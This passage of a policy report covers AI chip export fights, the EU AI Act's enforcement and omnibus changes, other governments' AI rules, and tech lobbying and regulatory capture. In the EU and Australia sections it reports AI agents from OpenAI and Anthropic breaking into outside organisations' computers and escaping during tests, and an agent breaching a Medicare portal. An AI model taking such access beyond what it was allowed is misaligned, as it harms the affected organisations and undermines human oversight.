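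Huang conceded that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. Nvidia had treated this as far-fetched when Anthropic raised it in 2025. Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that cloud customers outside the US would have to use its tracking software. When Banks asked why Huang now seemed to favour legislation that Nvidia had paid to defeat, Huang said he did not recall the comment.

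Congress had not passed the defence bill by December 4. Trump could still object, but Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests he may have to bargain. The bill would still allow H200 sales with a licence, but it would take the decision on Blackwell chips away from the president for at least 18 months, and Huang's access to Trump would matter much less.

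## How other governments' AI rules changed over the same two years

In January 2025 the European Union had the broadest AI law of any large economy, although most of it did not yet apply. South Korea had just passed a law, Japan was preparing one, and Britain and Australia had plans for binding rules. China already regulated chatbots. Their policies have since diverged. In the summer of 2026 the EU postponed many of its rules for users and suppliers of AI but began enforcing its rules for the companies that build the most powerful models.

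### What the EU requires of frontier developers

The EU's AI Act regulates most AI according to its use. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It also lists "high-risk" uses, including sorting job applications, scoring loan applicants and assisting in surgery.

A separate chapter of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, whatever people use them for. Every developer that offers such a model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including help with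 biological weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of human control. They must report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold, but does not need permission to release the model.

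These duties have applied since August 2, 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, but those that don't sign it must still obey the Act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral among the signatories. Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

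For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models, order developers to reduce risks and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The first investigation

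The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained these powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By then agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations' computers during tests. On September 11 a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

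In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Commission was investigating both companies over the break-ins. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). Without naming the companies, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

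The case may expose a gap in the law. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Constantin notes that lawyers told reporters the Act therefore doesn't cover the incidents. The Commission has a reasonable answer, because some duties clearly begin before release, including the duty to notify it about a large model. Its 2025 guidelines also treat a model's lifecycle as starting with the main training run. The exemption would also be hard to invoke for a model that was already on sale when its agents escaped.

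*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. If the lawyers are right about the exemption, that power will cover little of what happens inside a laboratory, leaving much the same gap as Trump's June order on model review.

Staffing is another limit. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 employees, including 34 on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more employees, but those posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

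### What the omnibus postponed, weakened and added

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The part on AI became law in July 2026. Parliament had approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

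It mainly delayed the high-risk rules. The start date for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The start date for AI inside products already covered by their own safety laws moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the omnibus, attributes the delay mainly to missing technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up regulators. The standards matter because a company that follows them can presume it complies with the law. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standards only in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its author has since updated.

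Late standards justify postponing rules, but they do not explain why the omnibus also weakened some. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, and now only have to take measures to support this. Fewer products count as high-risk, because AI that only improves convenience or performance is no longer a "safety component" unless its failure would endanger people or property. Most of the Act's requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028.

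The omnibus made other rules stricter. From December 2, 2026, it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A supplier breaks the ban if it designed the system for this purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable result and adequate safeguards are not in place. The US Justice Department, by contrast, has backed xAI's challenge to a similar ban in Minnesota.

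The AI Office also gained power over products, such as chatbots, that a developer builds on its own model. Its officials can now enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. To make a company cooperate, the office can impose penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €5.5 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €40 billion.

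*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes, calls it misleading to say that the EU delayed the AI Act, because nothing already in force was rolled back. That is nearly right, except that the EU weakened the staff training duty, which had applied since February 2025. The EU did not postpone frontier developers' duties on general-purpose models. The delay mostly helps employers, banks, manufacturers and the companies that sell them AI tools, including large US software companies.

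Transparency rules also took effect on August 2, 2026. Companies must tell users when they are talking to a chatbot, label deepfakes, and put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. The omnibus gave suppliers of existing systems four extra months to add the marks.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the omnibus for doing too little. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mostly gave the EU more time. A Commission official had insisted that "simplification is not deregulation" (Cyprus Mail, *EU to delay high risk AI rules until 2027*, 2025).

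### Lobbying in Brussels

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on lobbying the EU in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of corporate power. Inside Telecom's *EU Tech Rules Face US Pressure* reports that the technology industry as a whole raised its annual spending on EU lobbying from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. Like US disclosures, these totals do not show how much was spent on lobbying about AI.

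*Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the Commission's proposals with what the industry had requested. It examines eight major changes to EU digital law, covering privacy as well as AI. Seven closely matched the positions of large technology companies and their associations, according to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026). Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also found that Google, Microsoft and Meta had met far-right members of the European Parliament more often before the proposal came out (The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules*).

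The match between American companies' requests and the Commission's proposal does not prove that one caused the other, particularly since many others made the same request. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness had alarmed officials in Brussels, later called for a pause in the high-risk rules. The Commission would have faced strong demand for a delay within Europe even without pressure from American companies.

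The final law also gave companies less than the proposal did. The Commission had wanted to drop companies' general duty to train their staff, but legislators kept a softer version. Parliament's amendments included the ban on intimate images. The wider changes to privacy law that the campaign groups criticised are in a separate bill, and Loyens & Loeff, in *Digital omnibus on AI agreement*, expects negotiations on it to last well into 2027.

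Companies could also influence the rules for general-purpose models earlier, when 13 experts appointed by the Commission drafted the code of practice. More than 1,000 people took part in workshops, but the same two campaign groups complained that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI had privileged access (Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*). The US government opposed the code, calling it hostile to innovation. The Commission published it anyway in July 2025, and most of the companies accused of weakening it then signed.

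### US trade threats and the replies

The Trump administration has pressed foreign governments over digital rules mainly through trade. In February 2025 Trump told officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign taxes and regulations that hurt American technology companies. That August he threatened higher tariffs and limits on US chip exports for countries that kept such measures. The European Commission replied that the EU and its members had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on their territory.

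In November 2025, days after the Commission proposed the omnibus, Commerce Secretary Lutnick offered the EU relief from steel tariffs if it softened its digital rules. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called this blackmail. The following month the US barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online content, from entering the country. The Commission condemned the ban.

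The threats grew in the summer of 2026. In June Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on imports from EU countries that planned new taxes on digital services (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). In July US lawmakers urged him to investigate the EU's digital competition and content laws under Section 301, a trade provision that lets the US impose tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Days later, after the Commission fined Google €890 million under the competition law, Trump announced such an investigation and was also considering a tariff (Ingham, 2026, *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*). He accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and taxpayers (CBS News, 2026, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

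The Commission still began enforcing the AI Act on schedule in August, and within weeks it was questioning American developers. Soares reported that researchers and civil society groups had urged it to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". The omnibus also did not change the digital competition and online content laws, the two that Trump attacked most.

Smaller economies have found it harder to resist US pressure. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. In a November 2025 trade agreement, South Korea promised that its rules on online platforms would not discriminate against American companies. Britain kept its digital tax, and partly for that reason the US suspended a technology agreement in December 2025, three months after the two countries had signed it.

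These threats were mostly about taxes, competition and online content, where US companies had already paid large sums, and few concerned AI models. Washington objected more directly to the code of practice, but did not tie that objection to a specific tariff. The threats could have made governments more cautious about regulating AI as well, though their effect is hard to separate from governments' own worries about falling behind.

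### Britain's missing bill

Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The government has repeatedly postponed the bill that would introduce them. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying it partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. That month, Britain joined the US in refusing to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit.

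Three days after the summit, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or free speech. Like its US counterpart, which was also renamed, it still tests models for dangerous capabilities. It tests models from leading American developers, usually under voluntary agreements, and the two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in 2024. The British institute cannot block a release or require a company to submit a model.

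Britain regulates some harms from AI through older laws. In January 2026 Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act into Musk's platform X over sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok. The Act allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue. It protects users from illegal and harmful content but does little to address dangerous model capabilities, such as the ability to attack a power grid.

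### China, South Korea and Japan

China's legally binding rules on generative AI services have been in force since August 2023. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a company normally has to complete a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services. Under the technical standard for these assessments, companies test a model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, many of which involve political content, discrimination and privacy.

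Since September 2025, China has required services to put visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video that could mislead people, and hidden labels in the files. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added the law's first mention of AI and raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. But legislators have put off a comprehensive AI law, and the rules on generative AI exempt models that companies develop but don't offer to the public.

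South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies must tell people when they are using generative AI, and must manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care, hiring and lending. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. When the law took effect, the science ministry said that no existing model met all the criteria for this duty.

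The largest fine under South Korea's AI law is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. South Korea went from having no AI law to having a binding one, but a large developer that broke it would face little consequence beyond damage to its reputation.

Japan went further towards promoting AI. The government said it wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Its 2025 AI law created a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister. Companies are asked to cooperate with government policy but have hardly any new duties. Officials can investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance, but the law contains no fines.

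### Australia after the Medicare breach

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. It abandoned them in its National AI Plan of December 2025, which relied on existing laws and a new AI safety institute. However, Australia's online safety regulator brought companion chatbots under binding codes to protect children, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

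In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tougher rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

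The three-month silence is a stronger argument for a new law than the breach itself, because computer intrusion is already a crime. A duty to report serious incidents would directly address the silence. California's reporting duty does not help a foreign government unless somebody passes the information on.

### Strictness and direction compared

The table shows the rules as of early December 2026. For most countries, the largest penalty comes from a law that covers more than frontier models.

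| Government | Binding or voluntary | Testing before release | Largest penalty | Regulator | Change since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary at federal level, binding in some states | Voluntary government review of up to 30 days | No federal fine for skipping review; up to $3 million per violation in New York from 2027 | No single federal regulator | Biden's reporting duty repealed; officials now intervene case by case |
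| European Union | Binding | Developers must test the most capable models; no approval needed | €35 million or 7% of turnover for banned uses; €15 million or 3% for general-purpose models | AI Office and national authorities | Model rules enforced, two kinds of content banned, high-risk rules delayed |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary for frontier models | Voluntary, by the AI Security Institute | 10% of revenue under the Online Safety Act | Existing regulators such as Ofcom | Frontier AI bill postponed |
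| China | Binding | Security assessment and filing before most public launches | 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law; 5% of turnover under the privacy law | Cyberspace Administration of China | Labelling rules and higher fines added |
| South Korea | Binding | Developers of the largest models must assess risks; no approval needed | 30 million won | Ministry of Science and ICT | New law in force, fines suspended at first |
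| Japan | Mostly voluntary | Voluntary | None under the AI law | AI Strategy Headquarters coordinates policy | New law to promote AI |
| Australia | Mostly voluntary | Voluntary | A$49.5 million under online safety codes | Existing regulators | Mandatory guardrails dropped, then tougher rules planned |

Other governments have also resisted regulation. Britain and Japan, like the US, leave the testing of frontier models to voluntary cooperation, and Australia chose to do the same until an American company's AI agent entered a government system. The US is unusual in that its national government has tried to stop states from regulating AI and has threatened other countries over their digital rules.

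The US government has also used more force against a developer than its opposition to regulation would suggest. The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 led Anthropic to take two models offline, without a law written for the purpose. The European Commission has only talked about withdrawing models in extreme cases.

Not every government is deregulating. China and South Korea have added binding duties, and the EU now enforces rules on frontier models that it could not enforce in 2025. The EU's changes to its high-risk rules and Australia's plan of December 2025 fit the description of deregulation much better. Britain is a different case because it postponed rules it had never adopted. Governments that loosened their rules mostly did so for everyday business uses of AI, or before the break-ins of mid-2026.

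China's record also complicates Trump's main argument against binding rules, that they would make the US lose its lead. Chinese developers have produced the strongest open-weight models while filing their public services with a regulator. But China's rules largely control content and would not slow a training run, so its record does not show that every rule would be harmless. A limit on how fast capabilities may grow, like the one in the SAFE AI Act before Congress, would be a much heavier burden, and none of the seven governments has imposed one.

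## What the companies gave, what they asked for and what they got

Other governments also chose light rules for frontier models, so lobbying in Washington cannot be the only explanation for the US approach. This section compares what companies paid and asked for with what they received, to judge how much lobbying explains.

### Lobbying budgets

The table shows federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. Most of the 2025 figures come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. The 2024 figures for Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft are calculated from the percentage changes in that analysis. The last column adds first-quarter figures from Tech Oversight to second-quarter figures from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

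| Company | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 24.3 | 26.3 | 13.1 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 14.9 | 16.6 | 9.4 |
| Microsoft | 10.3 | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| Nvidia | 0.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic | 0.7 | Just over 3 | 3.6 |

Amazon spent $17.9 million on lobbying in 2025, slightly less than the year before, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz spent $1.8 million in 2024, The American Bazaar reported. The firm had already spent $1.44 million by the middle of 2025, based on quarterly figures in Axios (2025).

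Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, again the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), published by the news arm of the government watchdog POGO, put combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier.

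Lobbying spending rose fastest at the companies with the most urgent problems in Washington. Nvidia spent nearly eight times as much in 2025 as in 2024, while it was fighting chip controls. Anthropic set a record in the first quarter of 2026, when the Pentagon cut it off, and another in the second, when the Commerce Department restricted its models. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards that spring, and met White House officials and members of Congress.

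It is risky to treat a large lobbying budget as the cause of a favourable policy, because companies also spend more after an unfavourable one. Nvidia's lobbying spending tripled to $1.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). But the government agreed to license H20 sales in July, the first month of that quarter, so most of the extra money probably came too late to affect the decision.

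### What the totals conceal

Nobody outside these companies knows how much of the money went to lobbying on AI policy, because each report gives one total for all issues. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta lobbied on children's online safety as well as on AI regulation and chip exports, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz's reports also cover digital assets and money-laundering rules.

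It is also hard to say where AI policy ends. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that Amazon's lobbyists worked on "data centers" and "grid modernization", and Oracle's on power for AI data centres. A search for bills on AI safety would miss electricity rules, which may matter more to these companies than safety rules do.

Bloomberg Government tried to separate AI lobbying from other lobbying and found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. That figure must include some work on other subjects, and it also includes money from opponents of the AI companies, such as copyright holders.

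Companies also spend through trade groups. The Data Center Coalition, which represents data centre developers, spent $360,000 in the third quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the second, according to OpenSecrets.

Researchers also count lobbying spending differently. Issue One's figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia add up to about $4.4 million for the second quarter of 2026, while POGO's growth rate implies about $6.1 million. Double counting may explain the gap, because a company with its own lobbyists must include the fees of outside firms in its total, and adding those firms' own reports counts the fees again. For Alphabet in 2025, the DeepLearning.AI article gives $13.1 million and Issue One gives $16.6 million, perhaps because only one of them includes subsidiaries.

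Senator Jim Banks claimed that Nvidia spent $5 million fighting his GAIN AI Act. Nvidia spent $4.95 million on lobbying on all subjects in 2025, so Banks was probably quoting that total.

### Gifts to Trump's causes

Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration, and Microsoft gave $750,000, according to the Brennan Center. Sam Altman of OpenAI personally gave $1 million. The five companies supplied about 2 percent of the record $239 million that the inaugural committee raised. A gift of that size is unlikely to have made a company stand out, but a company that gave nothing might have worried that officials would notice.

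Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft also pledged money for Trump's new White House ballroom. The White House named donors but not the amounts they gave. The size of one contribution is known from a September 2025 legal settlement, in which Alphabet's YouTube agreed to pay $22 million towards the ballroom to end Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his account. Meta had settled a similar suit that January for $25 million, most of it for his presidential library.

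The largest gifts came from individuals. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. The Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on the executive branch, reports that Marc Andreessen gave MAGA Inc. $3 million in spring 2025, after giving $4.5 million to another pro-Trump super PAC during the 2024 campaign. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump and other Republicans in 2024. These sums are separate from the money AI donors put into the midterm elections.

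The gifts are hard to match to favours. The Brockmans' donation came before the December 2025 order against state AI laws, an order OpenAI had lobbied for. But six months later the administration still pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The Justice Department helped Musk's company xAI in court against Colorado and Minnesota, which is at least consistent with a return on his spending. But the department's argument in Colorado also fitted the administration's wider campaign against diversity policies, so it might have intervened anyway.

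### Partnerships with the government

Companies also gave the administration projects to announce. The day after the inauguration, Altman appeared at the White House with Trump to launch Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX to spend up to $500 billion of private money on American data centres over four years. Trump could present the plan as an early economic success, and he promised to help the companies with permits and electricity.

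Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up research by connecting the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data with AI models. The following month, the department signed collaboration agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI and Amazon's cloud business. The companies supply models, chips or computing services, and in return can work with scientists at the national laboratories on problems useful for improving their products.

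Other promises cost the companies less or addressed a political problem. In June 2025, more than 60 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed a White House pledge to provide schools with AI tools, training or funding. Students who learn with a company's tools may later become its customers. In March 2026, as anger over electricity bills grew, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI pledged to pay for the power supplies their data centres need. The pledge protected Trump from some of the blame for rising bills, and the companies had their own reasons to calm local opposition.

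What the companies received in return is easier to list than to value:

- **Contracts.** In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In August OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 for the first year, which brought them users but almost no revenue.
- **Land and permits.** The Energy Department chose four federal sites for data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Trump's July 2025 order made permits faster for large projects generally, including those of companies that had given him nothing.
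- **Access.** Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang, Andreessen and Oracle's Larry Ellison received seats on a White House advisory council. Issue One says the White House also intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety planned for July 2026.

The hearing is the most troubling of these if Issue One's account is right, because the benefit went to two executives personally and had no obvious public purpose. Faster permits, by contrast, served an aim Trump had announced.

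Partnering with the federal government did not protect Anthropic from being designated a supply chain risk. The company joined the Genesis Mission in December 2025, and the Pentagon made the designation less than three months later.

### What counts as regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry turns regulation to its own advantage at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because rules can keep out competitors. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard for showing capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Under their standard, a researcher must identify what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry intended this shift and helped cause it.

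People on both sides of the AI debate use the term "regulatory capture". In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a capture strategy based on scaring people into supporting rules that would hurt startups. Sacks's critics use the term when companies persuade officials to leave them unregulated, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive" capture. Supporting either accusation requires evidence that the company changed the outcome, not just that it was satisfied with the policy.

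Political scientists find it hard to show that lobbying changed a policy, for three reasons. Officials may have agreed with a company before it contacted them. Companies lobby hardest when they expect an unfavorable policy, so lobbying can look useless even when it helps. And a successful lobbyist may keep a proposal from being written, which leaves researchers no proposal to study.

The broadest attempt to address these problems is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues. To avoid picking only famous fights, they drew lobbyists at random from disclosure reports and asked each about the federal issue they had worked on most recently, which produced 98 issues. The researchers interviewed more than 300 people, identified the groups on each side and followed the issues for up to four years. The side with more money won hardly more often than the other, and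 on most issues policy did not change.

Their explanation was that rich and poor groups often ended up on the same side, and that existing policy already reflected earlier victories by powerful groups. Defending that policy was much easier than changing it. They did not conclude that money is useless. AI policy fits this pattern well. The US had no federal law on frontier models in 2025, so companies that wanted none only needed new bills to fail. The bills have failed so far, whether because of the companies or for other reasons. The same companies lost on the moratorium on state laws, which required Congress to act.

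Lobbying can be worth the money even when it has little influence. Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) estimates that lobbying barely changed the chances of energy bills passing in Congress in 2007 and 2008. The average return was still over 130 percent, because the bills were worth so much to the companies. Nvidia had even more at stake relative to what it spent. The DeepLearning.AI article puts the sales it lost to chip controls on China at about $50 billion. If its $4.95 million of lobbying raised the chance of recovering those sales by one hundredth of a percentage point, the expected revenue would have covered the cost.

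There is less research on AI lobbying specifically. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials consider, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The interviews show where experts think influence occurs, but neither this study nor the 2026 study of public comments by Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues measured that influence.

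### Twelve decisions

The next table lists federal AI policy decisions, whether companies got what they wanted from each, and whether something other than their lobbying would probably have produced the same result. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Decision | Who wanted what | Who won | Would another cause suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's AI order, January 2025 | Andreessen and other investors for | The investors | Yes: Trump had promised it in 2023 |
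| Restriction of H20 chip sales, April 2025 | Nvidia against | Security officials | Yes: rivalry with China |
| End of Biden's chip diffusion rule, May 2025 | Nvidia for, Anthropic against | Nvidia | Yes: allies' complaints and hostility to Biden's policies |
| Moratorium on state AI laws, July 2025 | Microsoft, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz for, states and child-safety groups against | The opponents | Yes: public concern and support for states' rights |
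| Faster permits and federal land for data centres, July 2025 | Most AI companies for | The companies | Yes: economic growth and rivalry with China |
| Freedom to train models on copyrighted work, July 2025 | OpenAI and Google for, copyright holders against | Neither, as the plan left it out | Partly: courts were already considering it |
| Sales of H200 chips to China, December 2025 | Nvidia for, Anthropic against | Nvidia | Partly: trade diplomacy and the payment to the government |
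| Removal of the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill, December 2025 | Nvidia for, Microsoft and Anthropic against | Nvidia | Partly: the White House may have wanted to keep control of exports |
| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz for | The companies, though they got no statute | Partly: Trump's dislike of regulation |
| Shorter government review of new models, June 2026 | Sacks and reportedly Musk and Zuckerberg against the longer draft, which OpenAI supported | The draft's opponents, in part | Not easily: Trump cancelled the signing within hours of their calls |
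| Export restrictions on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Anthropic against | The Commerce Department | Yes: security alarm |
| Slower AI development, September 2026 | Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives for | Trump, who refused | Yes: economic growth and rivalry with China |

Companies won at least part of what they wanted in seven of the twelve decisions, but three of those seven are easy to explain without the companies' influence. Lobbying probably mattered most in the other four: the H200 sales, the GAIN AI Act, the order against state laws and the shorter review. In each, the companies had Trump on their side or won him over. His administration also supported the moratorium, but its support helped much less once senators had to vote in public on an issue that voters understood.

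Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China is the clearest sign of industry influence. The administration used rivalry with China to justify much of its AI policy, and that rivalry was a reason to block the sales. Trump's other reasons were trade talks and a 25 percent payment to the US government, but they do not explain why he chose a chip so much more powerful than the H20. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wanted the sales and had met Trump repeatedly.

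AI companies or their leaders took opposite sides in four of the decisions, so it makes little sense to ask whether "the industry" won those. Microsoft spent about twice as much on lobbying as Nvidia in 2025 but lost to it over the GAIN AI Act, although Microsoft may have spent little of that money on the bill.

The table has weaknesses that Baumgartner and colleagues avoided. It lists well-known decisions, where public attention most limits what lobbyists can do. A little-noticed change to a procurement rule, or a bill that a legislator was too nervous to introduce, would be better evidence of influence but is much harder to find.

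### The case that lobbying drove policy

Advocacy groups tend to treat total spending as evidence of influence. Issue One says that the industry's $71 million of lobbying in 2025 "paid off", and cites the December order, which it says "imposed a moratorium" on AI regulation, although the order left state laws in force. A favourable decision that follows a payment does not prove that the payment caused it.

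The argument for industry influence is stronger if it starts before Trump took office, because donors may have helped to produce his dislike of regulation, or at least to choose the officials who acted on it. The table lists that dislike as an alternative to lobbying, but the two may be connected. Andreessen said in December 2024 that he was spending "half" his time at Mar-a-Lago, where he helped guide decisions on staff, according to the Revolving Door Project. Sacks, an investor who had raised money for Trump, became the White House's AI adviser, and former colleagues of such officials have little need to lobby them.

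The details of the policy support this argument. Trump's December order appears to use a theory about interstate commerce that Andreessen Horowitz had published three months earlier. A general preference for small government would not have led officials to that theory, which is hard to reconcile with Republicans' usual support for states' rights. The policy also went against public opinion, which favoured AI safety rules. If neither public opinion nor the party's principles explain the order, lobbying by the companies that called for it is a natural explanation.

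Michael Beckel of Issue One told Fortune (2026) that companies want friends in Washington "who will listen to their perspectives", a more modest claim that is easier to defend. A donor who gets a hearing can win some decisions without controlling policy. The calls before the cancelled signing of May 2026 fit this description, since the callers got a shorter review but had to accept the rest of the order.

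### The case that it did not

At a campaign event in Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel Biden's AI order. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz announced their support for him seven months later. The investors therefore backed a candidate who already agreed with them on this central decision. Their money may have been one of many things that helped him win.

The companies also lost when they lobbied hardest. Eight large technology companies spent $36 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, a record according to Minkin's analysis for Issue One. The Senate then rejected the moratorium 99 to 1. Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, and in that time the government cut it off from military work and forced two of its models offline. In June 2026 executives wanted a predictable written process for releasing models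 but got a secret framework.

Some of the money supported regulation. Public First Action had already raised tens of millions of dollars to support stronger safeguards when Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, wrongly told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The lobbying totals also include spending on both sides. Anthropic outspent OpenAI and lobbied for stronger chip controls, which Nvidia opposed.

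This argument is strongest against the idea that companies bought US policy as a whole. It is weaker against the claim about staff, because losing a Senate vote doesn't show who advised Trump or how they got their jobs. To settle that claim, researchers would need to know whom Trump would have appointed without his donors' advice, and no disclosure law covers conversations about hiring at a president-elect's private club.
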